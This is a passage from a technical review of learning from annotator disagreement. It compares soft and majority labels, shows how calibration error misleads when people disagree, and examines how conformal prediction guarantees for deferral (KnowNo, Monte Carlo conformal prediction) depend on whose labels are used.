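Smoothing brought the model closer to the votes on average by making it less confident about everything. It didn't help the model rank items by how much people disagree about them, which the last column measures. A system needs that ranking to defer contested cases. Accuracy barely differed between majority labels (76.9%) and soft labels (77.8%).

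Singh and colleagues also found that soft labels gave better probabilities on ChaosNLI, a politeness dataset and a hard subset of CIFAR-10H. They report that KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but in their own results it fell by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on the politeness dataset and 32% on the CIFAR-10H subset, an average of about 20%. Their entropy correlation on ChaosNLI rose from 0.130 to 0.284, still well below what Kohli's model reached with majority labels. Kohli retrained a whole language model that had already been trained on the task, whereas Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a frozen one, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of label.

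*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. Vote shares and repeated single annotations each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric, and more elaborate methods rarely did better. Eight of the ten exceptions for vote shares were on metrics that count the majority label as correct. Someone who only wants to predict the majority label therefore has less to gain from the other votes.

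Some reported gains rest on little data. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether news documents support or oppose a claim, using three annotators per document. Soft labels raised the accuracy of their better model from 56.1% to 60.4%, but the test set had only 139 documents, so the model classified just six more documents correctly. Using the votes also does not always help. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) kept the majority label and gave more weight in training to cases with lopsided votes, but found no consistent benefit.

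### LeWiDi-2025: predicting the split or each voter

A model can predict that 30% of annotators will object without knowing which ones. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning with disagreements, which used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. In Task A, teams predicted the vote shares on each item, and in Task B they predicted how each annotator had labelled it. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and 11 of them attempted Task B.

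The same three systems took the top places in both tasks, and all three predicted each annotator's labels and then added up those predictions to get the shares. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. The ranking alone is weak support, because the top two systems also used large language models while several of their rivals used much smaller ones. An experiment by the winning team is better evidence. Giving its model examples of an annotator's earlier labels brought large gains on all the datasets, while adding demographic information made almost no difference.

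But a system can sometimes predict the split without information about the annotators. One team that used no such information tied for first place on Task A for irony. Its predictions were an average distance of 0.428 from the true shares, compared with 0.422 for the overall winner.

Task B was much easier with a small pool of annotators. On the inference dataset, VariErr NLI, which had four annotators, the best system got 12.4% of the labels wrong, compared with 34.5% for always guessing the most frequent label. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators and about five labels per item, the best system got 28.9% wrong, compared with 31.6% for the most frequent label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

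The point about proper scoring rules also applies to Task A. For irony, Leonardelli and colleagues scored predictions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute gaps between the predicted and observed shares. Suppose 90% of the population would call a reply ironic. Five random annotators will all call it ironic 59% of the time. On average, a system that predicts 100% will be off by 0.10 per label, while one that predicts the true 90% will be off by 0.12. With so few votes, this measure rewards overconfidence on nearly unanimous items.

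### Two comments that both read 70/30

Two comments can each get 70% "toxic" votes for different reasons. The first is so ambiguous that each annotator would call it toxic on seven days out of ten. The second contains a reclaimed slur, which seven in ten annotators always call toxic and the other three never do. Both comments get the same soft label, so the model is trained toward the same target for both.

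| | Everyone wavers | Two stable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "toxic" votes | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that two random people agree | 58% | 58% |
| Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | 58% | 100% |
| Chance that one person calls two comments of this kind toxic | 49% | 70% |

The usual training methods treat the votes on a comment as independent draws from a single distribution. This assumption describes the wavering annotators well but not the two groups. It still gives the right vote shares for the two groups if each comment goes to a fresh random sample of people, so you can't see the mistake in the shares. The difference appears only in the last two rows, where the same person answers more than once.

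This difference matters when the system defers a comment to a moderator. If everyone wavers, the same moderator might rule differently next week. If there are two groups, you can predict the ruling once you know the moderator's group, and 30% of people would reliably reject the majority's answer.

Most real splits probably reflect both wavering annotators and stable disagreement between groups. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. On a comment that splits 70/30, that rate would be 42% if every annotator answered with 70/30 odds each time, and zero if two groups each held to their answers. But the 25% is an average over easy and hard items, so we can't use it to work out how any particular comment divides.

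Asking annotators about their doubts is quicker than asking them every question twice. Pavlovic and colleagues asked annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The averaged soft label is 50/50 both when everyone is unsure whether a scrawl is a 3 or an 8 and when half are sure it is a 3 and half are sure it is an 8. To distinguish these cases, they also recorded the share of annotators who chose "unsure" at least once. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) goes further by collecting a soft label from each person. This gave the best training signal when only one annotator was available, but it takes longer per picture, and it is unclear whether it is still better than collecting many quick votes once annotators' time is counted.

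Models with one output per annotator can also distinguish the two comments, if they learn each annotator's habits from other comments. For the ambiguous comment, all ten outputs would be near 0.7. For the slur, seven would be near 1 and three near 0. Kurniawan and colleagues combined the outputs in two ways, by averaging them and by counting how many exceed 0.5. The average is about 0.7 for both comments, so averaging discards the difference again. The count is ten out of ten for the ambiguous comment and seven out of ten for the slur, which separates them but makes the ambiguous one look unanimous. A developer who wants to know both how people would vote and why they differ has to keep the separate outputs.

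### How many votes, and whose

If the true share is 70% and the annotators are a random sample, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), where n is the number of votes. With 100 votes this is 4.6 percentage points, and with five votes it is 20. Five votes can't produce a share of 70%; the closest they can get is 60% or 80%. All five votes will be "toxic" 17% of the time, which hides the disagreement, and the majority will be "not toxic" 16% of the time.

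One simple fix is to add an imaginary vote for each label before calculating the shares, as Kang and Mussmann do with the Civil Comments dataset. Five "toxic" votes out of five then become six out of seven, or 86%. This prevents a handful of votes from producing certainty, but it also makes comments that everyone would agree on look slightly disputed.

Rough vote shares are less of a problem for training than for judging a single comment, because errors on different comments partly cancel out. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and measured how much each subset achieved of the improvement that 100-vote soft labels gave over majority labels.

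| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Ten votes per item are nearly enough to get the shares about right on average, but finding the contested items takes 20 to 50. On chatbot conversations from DICES, three votes gave 90% of the improvement in the shares and 62% of the improvement in finding contested items, so the pattern also appears outside language inference. The ChaosNLI figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kohli always used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training. The figures also assume a fixed number of items, and a team with a limited budget might do better to label more comments with fewer votes each.

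With very few votes, the choice between vote shares and single annotations may matter too. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on five votes per CIFAR-10H picture and got a cross-entropy of 0.586 with vote shares, but 0.560 when they drew one of the five votes at random for each pass through the data. Both methods used the same five votes, so the gain can't come from extra information. The changing labels probably help by keeping the model from fitting rough shares too closely, since the gain was larger on pictures where the five votes matched the full distribution less well. With all the votes, the two methods were practically equal (0.510 and 0.505). The differences are small and come from only five training runs per setting.

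More votes reduce sampling error, but they can't correct for asking the wrong people. Suppose 90% of the annotators are outsiders to the community that uses a reclaimed slur, and 75% of them call a comment toxic. The other 10% are members, and 25% of them call it toxic. The overall share is then 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. Collecting 10,000 votes from the same pool would estimate that share to within about half a point, but it would still be far from the 25% among community members, for whom the comment was written.

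Recruited pools often differ from the people a decision affects. The CIFAR-10H workers signed up on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which hardly matters for labelling blurry pictures but would matter more for language. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related posts differently from academic annotators. One dataset that Kurniawan and colleagues used contains legal problems described by members of the public seeking free help. Practising lawyers labelled the area of law, and their vote shares show how they divide over each problem. Lawyers are the right people to ask which area of law applies, but their votes would be a poor guide to whether the person seeking help found a reply insulting.

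Testing on new annotators doesn't remove this limit if they come from the same source. Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 ChaosNLI votes for each item and tested against the other 20. Soft labels kept their advantage, with an entropy correlation of 0.577 compared with 0.417 for the better of two smoothing settings. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of those 80 votes, but the other 20 came from the same recruited crowd.

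## Calibration when there is no single correct answer

Soft labels give a model a better target, but a developer still has to check the model's probabilities. The usual check is expected calibration error, which for most test sets is computed against the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that when people disagree, this check gives a bad score even to a model that predicts exactly how their votes split.

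### The perfect model that fails the test

The argument has six steps:

1. Every case has a single annotator distribution.
2. A model that reports it exactly should count as perfectly calibrated.
3. The standard test counts a prediction as correct if the model's most probable label is the majority label.
4. The perfect model always gives the majority label the highest probability, so its accuracy is 100%.
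5. Its confidence equals the majority's share of the votes, which is below 100% wherever people disagree.
6. Calibration error is the gap between accuracy and confidence, so the test finds the perfect model miscalibrated.

Suppose annotators are unanimous on 60 of 100 comments and split 70/30 on the other 40. A model that perfectly matches their votes gives the majority label 100% confidence on the 60 and 70% on the 40. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is always right, and its calibration error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It could reduce this error only by describing people less accurately. For example, a model that gives the majority label 100% on every comment has zero error, although it is badly wrong about how people would vote on 40 of them.

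The last four steps are definitions and arithmetic, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two. Baan and colleagues admit that a single annotator distribution is a simplification, because one set of votes can mix groups that would vote differently. The claim that the perfect model should count as calibrated depends on what its confidence is supposed to mean. If a platform wants to do whatever most annotators would do, it needs to know whether the majority would call a comment toxic. The perfect model has enough information to answer with certainty, so 70% confidence is too low. The standard test measures how well confidence predicts agreement with the majority, and it misleads only people who take it to show how many annotators would agree.

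When votes are noisy reports of a fact, the majority's share of the vote can also be lower than the probability that the majority is right. Suppose ten annotators label a blurry picture that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. Each vote for "cat" multiplies the odds of a cat by 7/3, and each vote for "dog" divides them by 7/3. A vote of seven to three for "cat" therefore gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97% that the picture shows a cat.

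In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) treated the winning label's vote share as its probability of being true in 39 datasets labelled by people. They found an average calibration error of 12 percentage points, and the shares were usually too low. They also proved that as a crowd grows, its vote shares can become calibrated in this sense only if annotators are, on average, almost never wrong.

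One of the 39 datasets is CIFAR-10H, the collection of tiny, blurry pictures. A 70/30 vote on one of these pictures is exactly right as a description of what people see, but underconfident as an estimate of what the camera photographed. The votes on the reclaimed slur aren't evidence about a further fact in the same way, so the case for treating 70% as the correct answer is much stronger there.

### The test on ChaosNLI

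Baan and colleagues tested this on roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items. They compared a perfect model, which reported the observed votes, with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on natural language inference, before and after temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for an overconfident model. It divides the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, T. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, a prediction of 90/10 becomes 75/25, because odds of 9 to 1 become √9 = 3 to 1. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled cases that weren't used in training. Baan and colleagues instead chose T = 2.0 because it gave the lowest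 calibration error on the test items, so their result is a best case for temperature scaling.

They also measured how far each prediction was from the votes on the same item, using the total variation distance:

DistCE = ½ Σ |f_k − π_k|

Here f_k is the model's probability for label k and π_k is the share of annotators who chose it. If a model predicts 90/10 and the annotators split 70/30, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Unlike expected calibration error, this measure needs no bins and gives a result for each item.

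| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the votes (DistCE) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Share of items with all labels in the same order as the votes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The perfect model has the worst calibration error of the three. Its error is 0.25 only because the majority label received 75% of the votes on average. The error would be smaller on ordinary data, because Nie and colleagues chose items for ChaosNLI that people had already disagreed about.

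Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error by almost 80% but its distance from the votes by only about 15%. It removed some of the largest errors but also worsened predictions that had closely matched the votes. For comparison, Baan and colleagues built two near-ideal models, each using the vote shares in a random 20 of an item's 100 votes as its prediction. The KL divergence between these two models' distributions of errors across items was 0.004. RoBERTa's divergence from one of them was 0.69 before scaling and 0.61 afterwards.

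DistCE is half the Manhattan distance used in LeWiDi-2025, so it has the same bias towards overconfident predictions when items have few votes, although Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. The bias hardly matters with 100 votes per item.

### Why fitting to majority labels leaves confidence too high

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps expected calibration error but changes the reference label. Its method draws one vote at random from the annotator distribution for each case, calculates the error against those votes, and averages the result over 100 rounds. The perfect model passes this test because when its confidence is 70%, a randomly drawn annotator agrees with it 70% of the time.

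Tao and colleagues then show what goes wrong when developers fit T to majority labels. Suppose a model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 on a group of comments, each of which 70% of annotators labelled toxic. As in training, the loss against majority labels keeps falling as the model's probability approaches 1, so the best T by that measure is as low as possible. The loss against the vote shares is lowest at a probability of 0.7. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 changes the odds from 9:1 to 7:3, which requires a T of about 2.6.

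In practice, a developer fits one T to the whole calibration set. Cases where the model confidently picked the wrong label raise the fitted T, so its value is a compromise. Under simplifying assumptions, Tao and colleagues prove that this value is too low whenever the model's confidence on contested cases is higher than the majority's share of the votes.

Tao and colleagues isolate the effect in a toy experiment with three clusters of points on a plane. All annotators agree about the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70% choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label there is always the same. They trained a small neural network on majority labels and then fitted T to majority labels on held-out points. The best T was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence.

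| | Error against majority labels | Error against the annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |

A developer who had only the majority labels would see the error fall by two thirds, but not that the other error had risen by half. If a third of the points are in the middle cluster and the network is almost certain about them, its confidence is 0.3 too high on a third of the data, which gives an error of about 10%, close to the final 9.64%. Two other common repairs, Platt scaling and histogram binning, ended at 9.70% and 9.65%.

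The toy example makes majority labels look worse than they usually are. Most real models start out overconfident, whether judged against majority labels or vote shares, so even majority labels lead to a T above 1, which helps. On ChaosNLI, fitting T to majority labels cut a larger RoBERTa model's error against the annotator distribution from 27.8% to 10.6%. It helped much less on CIFAR-10H. For the image classifier ResNet-50, majority labels gave T = 2.03 where the vote shares gave 3.18, and the error fell only from 5.0% to 4.3%. The remaining error was largest on the most disputed pictures, where accurate confidence matters most for a deferral rule. Confidence differed from the vote share by an average of about 18 percentage points on those pictures, compared with about 2 points on nearly unanimous ones.

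Baan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. After temperature scaling, their RoBERTa's predictions had more entropy than the votes, a sign of too little confidence. With three labels, both findings can be true. Suppose the votes split 70/30/0 and the model predicts 74/13/13. The model is overconfident about its top label, but its entropy is 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the votes, because it gives 13% to a label that nobody chose. Baan and colleagues also found that scaling moved probability to the least likely label, which annotators rarely used. A single T can lower the top probability only by raising others, even if no annotator would choose them.

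### Fitting to votes instead

The obvious remedy is to fit T to the vote shares. Tao and colleagues also tried three alternatives, none of which requires retraining the model. The table shows the error against the annotator distribution, in per cent, for four of the eight dataset-model combinations they tested.

| Adjustment | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | Skin lesions, EfficientNet | Skin lesions, ViT |
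|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 27.79 | 25.87 | 21.28 |
| T fitted to majority labels | 4.29 | 10.55 | 18.72 | 17.04 |
| T fitted to all votes | 1.51 | 3.22 | 9.76 | 7.10 |
| T fitted to one random vote per case | 1.45 | 2.82 | 10.09 | 7.47 |
| T fitted to smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 4.16 | 9.34 | 15.49 |
| Flexible map fitted to all votes | 1.25 | 2.57 | 8.35 | 6.32 |

Calibrating on one random vote per case works about as well as using all the votes. In all eight combinations, the two were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. As with training on repeated single annotations, a single vote is weak evidence about one picture, but T is only one number, and the noise mostly cancels out over 5,000 calibration pictures. The remedy therefore needs only one vote per case, but that vote has to come from a randomly chosen annotator. Using a label that a team settled by discussion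 would bring back the original problem, and if one person labelled every case, the model would become calibrated to that person.

Label smoothing doesn't need individual votes. Tao and colleagues set its strength using the average probability the model gives the majority label. If that average is 80%, they smooth by 20% before fitting T. This assumes that the average probability the model gives to other labels roughly matches how often people disagree. The assumption held well enough in most tests but failed for one of the skin lesion models, where smoothing reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

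The flexible map, which can raise or lower each label's probability separately, had the lowest error in the table. But when Tao and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to majority labels, the error on ChaosNLI was 11.6%, slightly worse than with a single T, so a more flexible method doesn't make up for the wrong labels.

The skin lesion results are weaker evidence, because no dermatologist voted on those pictures. Tao and colleagues generated nine votes per picture from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another. Every picture with a consensus diagnosis of melanoma had the same 73% chance of a vote for melanoma and 14% chance of a vote for a harmless mole, however clear the picture was. These votes can't show whether a method recognises the difficult pictures. They probably also make the flexible map look better than real votes would, because it is well suited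 to learning one pattern of confusion per diagnosis.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, test a case closer to content moderation. They trained models to predict whether cyberbullying was mild, moderate or severe, using 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. All five annotators gave the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments. The Brier score against the vote shares was 0.294 for the unadjusted model and 0.182 after fitting T to majority labels. A map with 12 parameters scored 0.164 when fitted to majority labels and 0.144 when fitted to the votes. Fitting it to one label per comment gave 0.146, almost the same as fitting it to the votes, which supports Tao and colleagues' finding about single votes.

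Because of sampling noise, even a perfect model would score about 0.069 here, so fitting T to majority labels closed half of the gap that a model could close. On two other datasets, about irony and abusive messages, a map fitted to the votes did no better than a T fitted to majority labels. Much of the benefit therefore comes from correcting overconfidence, which can be done with majority labels, and the extra gain from using votes varies a lot between tasks.

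### Is average calibration error still worth measuring?

Baan and colleagues conclude that expected calibration error doesn't apply to data with inherent disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues agree, and used KL divergence in their digit experiments because calibration error depends only on the top label. Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of majority labels but defend the average as a measure of how overconfident a model would seem to a user whose judgement is like a random draw from the annotators.

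Tao and colleagues are right that a random annotator removes the paradox, but errors on different cases can still cancel out. Suppose a model gives two comments a 60% probability of being toxic, when 85% of annotators would call the first toxic and 35% the second. The average is 60%, so the model's calibration error is zero, although DistCE is 0.25 for each comment. Under Yadav's costs, the system removes both. It should have sent the second to a person, because removing it has an expected loss of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a review. A low calibration error against random annotators therefore doesn't show that a deferral rule defers the right cases, though a high one is a good reason to distrust the rule.

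The random annotator may also be a poor stand-in for the user. In the irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues used, most men gave a different answer from most women on 26% of the items.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the confusion to researchers using a model's probabilities in two ways. Some use them to express how likely the model is to be wrong, and others to express how people would vote. If a model predicts 50/50, people may be evenly split, or the model may be unable to tell which answer is more likely. The paper recommends using the probabilities for human votes and estimating the model's own errors separately, for example with a second model trained to predict them. Calibration error measured against random annotators can't replace that second estimate, because a well-calibrated model can predict 50/50 in either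 case.

### Contested cases that never reach a person

Suppose a system handles 1,000 comments, of which 800 are clear and annotators split 70/30 on the other 200. The system predicts the majority label almost perfectly, and its developer has calibrated it against majority labels, so its confidence is close to 100% on every comment. Under Chow's rule with a 90% cut-off, it decides all 1,000 comments itself, and its calibration error against majority labels is close to zero. A randomly drawn annotator would object to 60 of its decisions, all on contested comments. A system that reported the vote shares would be 70% confident on the 200 contested comments and would defer all of them.

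Better models don't solve this. If a model often mispredicts the majority label on contested comments, its calibrated confidence on them will be lower, and it will defer some of them by accident. As it gets better at predicting the majority label, that confidence rises towards 100% and those deferrals stop. Tao and colleagues note a similar flaw in prediction sets calibrated on majority labels.

Fitting T to votes helps some deferral rules more than others. With two labels, changing T keeps all comments in the same order of confidence, so a platform that sends its least certain tenth to moderators would send the same comments. Changing T also cannot move a probability across 0.5. Under Yadav's costs, the bound for removal is 0.5, so the platform would still remove the sarcastic reply that the commercial classifier had scored at 0.96. Even a T of 2.6 would lower that score only to 0.77.

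At the lower bound of 0.1, by contrast, the same T raises a comment's score from 0.05 to 0.24, so the system sends it to a moderator instead of leaving it up. Fixing the removals would require a map that can move scores across 0.5, or a model that better recognises which comments divide people. Calibration alone may not produce such a model, since even after Bisharat and colleagues fitted their models to the votes, the models' uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than chance.

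## What a coverage guarantee promises when people disagree

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off that decides which labels stay in the prediction set, without changing the model's probabilities. Under Bary and colleagues' rule, the system acts only if that set contains exactly one label. The coverage guarantee holds even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated, which is a strong reason to base deferral on it. But the guarantee is about the reference label, so someone still has to decide whose judgement supplies that label.

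### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The standard version keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them only to find the cut-off. Suppose a developer has held out 99 labelled comments and wants 90% coverage.

1. The developer runs the model on all 99 comments and writes down the score it gives each comment's reference label. If that label is "toxic" and the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8.
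2. The developer sorts the scores and takes the tenth lowest as the cut-off. With n comments and a tolerated error rate of α, the position is α(n + 1), rounded down.
3. For a new comment, every label that scores at or above the cut-off goes into the prediction set.

If the cut-off is 0.35, a comment that the model scores 90/10 gets one label, so the system acts. A comment scored 60/40 gets both, so the system asks.

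The guarantee comes from counting. The set leaves out the new comment's reference label only if that label scores below the cut-off, which puts it among the ten lowest of all 100 scores. If the new comment comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so this happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A worse model gives lower scores to the reference labels, which lowers the cut-off and makes the sets larger, so the system asks more often.

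The guarantee holds only on average, though. Every miss could fall on one kind of comment, such as sarcasm, and coverage would still be 90%. The average is also over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so coverage with any particular set can be somewhat higher or lower.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this method to build a rule for robots called KnowNo. In one example, a user tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the user the options that passed and asks. In many cases the robot is asking for a fact about what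 the user meant, but the same test could be used to decide when to hand over a choice.

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks. If the correct option is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out, and if the set also contains other options, the user picks the correct one. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the correct option, and conformal prediction limits how often that happens.

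On the kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the same model was right 62% of the time. With a simpler rule, which adds options until their raw scores reach a chosen total, the robot had to ask for help in 81% of cases to match KnowNo's success rate. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out.

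The proof also depends on three premises about the tasks and the people, and disagreement affects all of them.

| Premise | What disagreement can do to it |
|---|---|
| New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks | It fails if the people who labelled the calibration tasks want different things from the people the robot will serve |
| Each task has one correct action, which the label records | It fails if the label is meant to speak for several people who want different actions |
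| The person the robot asks picks the correct action | It fails if that person would choose differently from whoever supplied the label |

For a robot with one user at a time, the second premise is more plausible than it first appears. Ren and colleagues define a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal, and they expect users to state their own intentions while the robot collects calibration data. If two users want different bowls, they create two scenarios, each with its own correct answer, and their disagreement only makes the instruction harder to interpret. The premise fails when outsiders guess what the user wants, or when the decision affects more people than the one who gave the instruction, as removing a comment does. The experiments don't test either situation. In one experiment, the user was a simulated person who always liked eggs and fruit and disliked donuts, and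 Ren and colleagues assumed throughout that the human helps faithfully.

A stronger version of the guarantee accounts for bad luck in the calibration set by holding for 99% of the sets a developer could draw. With 400 calibration scenarios, promising 85% coverage in this stronger sense means aiming for about 89%.

### Several acceptable actions

KnowNo also has an extension for tasks with more than one acceptable action, such as fetching a soda when either Coke or Sprite will do. During calibration, it uses the score of the acceptable action the model rates highest. The prediction set then contains that action with the promised probability, so the robot only has to find one action the user would accept.

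This works for a person who would be happy with either drink. It goes wrong if the list of acceptable actions combines the preferences of people who would each accept only one. Suppose 70% of users want only Coke, 30% want only Sprite, and the developer records both drinks as acceptable. Calibration then always uses the higher of the two drinks' scores, which pushes the cut-off up, and the robot may bring everyone Coke without asking. Every delivery counts as a success, although 30% of users got the wrong drink. Recording both answers can therefore lead to fewer questions than recording the answer of one random user.

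The extension to tasks with several steps also requires the user to pick the acceptable action that the model ranks highest. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options in the model's order and ask the user to choose the first acceptable one. If a user would accept either drink but names the lower-ranked one, the proof doesn't cover that case.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, built on KnowNo by having the language model reason from similar past examples before it scores the options, which keeps the same guarantee with fewer unnecessary questions. They argue that a robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous, so a low rate of asking isn't a sign of quality. They instead measure how often the robot asks when the task is clear (overasking) and how often it is wrong when it is certain (overstepping). Both measures are useful for any deferral rule.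 But Liang and colleagues calibrate on a single true intent per task, so on a contested case the overstep rate depends on whose intent the developer recorded.

### Skin conditions and the missing 10 points

Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured what happens when the reference label is the winner of a vote. They used 1,949 cases with photographs of skin conditions and 419 possible diagnoses. For each case, several dermatologists had listed the conditions they found plausible, in order of likelihood. When the lists are merged, a condition gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, and its share is its points divided by the total. For example, if one dermatologist lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 1 point (40%) and psoriasis gets 1.5 (60%).

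Stutz and colleagues first calibrated in the usual way, using only the condition with the largest share in each case, and aimed for 73% coverage. They chose this target, which is low for medicine, because the classifier's three best guesses included the winning condition 72.6% of the time. The sets contained the winning condition about as often as promised. But they captured only 62% of the dermatologists' opinion on average, measured by adding up the shares of all the conditions in each set. Over many random splits of the data, the shortfall averaged about 10 percentage points. Some sets left out conditions that the dermatologists had considered quite plausible, including a melanoma.

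The mathematics worked as intended. The guarantee was about the winning condition and didn't extend to what dermatologists think, because the calibration labels didn't contain that information.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

To fix this, Stutz and colleagues replace the winning label with labels drawn at random from the shares. In the eczema example, a draw gives "eczema" 40% of the time and "psoriasis" 60%. Everything else stays the same. They call this Monte Carlo conformal prediction.

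If the developer draws one label per case, the counting argument applies unchanged, and coverage of a randomly drawn opinion is at least 1 − α. However, the cut-off then depends on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing ten labels per case reduces this effect of chance, but the counting argument no longer applies, because it holds only for separate cases and not for ten copies of each. For this version, Stutz and colleagues can only prove coverage of 1 − 2α.

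The factor of two comes from averaging. For each of the ten draws, one can calculate the fraction of calibration scores, counting the new case's own, that are no higher than a given label's score. A low fraction means the label fits badly, and the label goes into the set only if the fraction is above α. With a single draw, the reference label's fraction is α or lower at most α of the time. The average of ten such fractions needn't have this property, because all ten depend on the same cases. A general result about averages guarantees only that the average will be α or lower at most 2α of the time.

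| Version | Proven coverage | Proven coverage if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One label per case | 1 − α | 90% |
| Several labels per case | 1 − 2α | 80% |
| Several labels, with extra calibration cases to correct the averages | (1 − α)(1 − δ) | 89.1% if δ = 0.01 |

The 80% figure is pessimistic, since coverage with several labels was close to 1 − α in practice. For the skin conditions, using ten labels per case raised coverage of the dermatologists' opinion to the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. A system that acts only when the set contains one condition would therefore send many more cases to a person.

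Even the corrected guarantee is about a label drawn from the dermatologists' merged opinion, not the disease the patient has. The calibration data don't record the actual disease, because identifying it would often take invasive tests. The rule for merging opinions is also a choice. If only first places counted, the two dermatologists in the example would be split 50/50 instead of 40/60. That could change the cut-off, and the developer could still truthfully report the same coverage. If every dermatologist overlooked the same rare disease, the sets could leave it out every time and still meet the guarantee.

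Stutz and colleagues correctly reply that calibrating on majority labels makes the same kind of assumption without stating it. For skin conditions, the merged opinion at least stands in for a fact that a biopsy could check. Votes on toxicity may not correspond to any such fact, so the choice of annotators and merging rule matters even more.

### Votes that hide doubt

Monte Carlo conformal prediction also relies on annotators' votes to reflect their doubts. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,256 images of galaxies that emit strong radio waves from lobes on either side. Astronomers classify these galaxies by whether the lobes fade with distance from the centre or end in bright spots, and a few hybrids have one lobe of each kind. Eight astronomers labelled images for the study, and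 their labels and the dataset's original ones gave an average of 4.7 per image.

Several of the astronomers said they chose the bright-spot class whenever an image was too blurry to tell. A blurry galaxy could therefore get a unanimous vote from people who were all unsure. Walls and colleagues warn that such votes make the cut-off too strict and the sets too small, so coverage may fall below the promised level. They can't check this, because nobody can get a closer look at the galaxies. The guarantee still holds for the votes the astronomers cast, but it may fail for the votes they would have cast if they could have expressed doubt on the form. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are and weighting their votes accordingly. Content moderators who remove a post whenever they are unsure would cause the same problem.

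Walls and colleagues had too few labelled galaxies to set aside the extra cases that the corrected version needs, so they restored the 1 − α guarantee another way. They drew 100 labels per galaxy, built a separate prediction set from each round of draws, and kept every label that appeared in at least one of the sets. Each set has the guarantee by itself, and adding labels to a set can't lower its coverage.

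Two of their results are discouraging for deferral. Set size was only weakly correlated with how much the annotators disagreed (r = 0.30), so a system that defers whenever the set has more than one label would miss many contested images. Set size was also very sensitive to the coverage target. At 84% coverage almost all sets contained one label, but at 85% many contained two or three.

### A thousand cases

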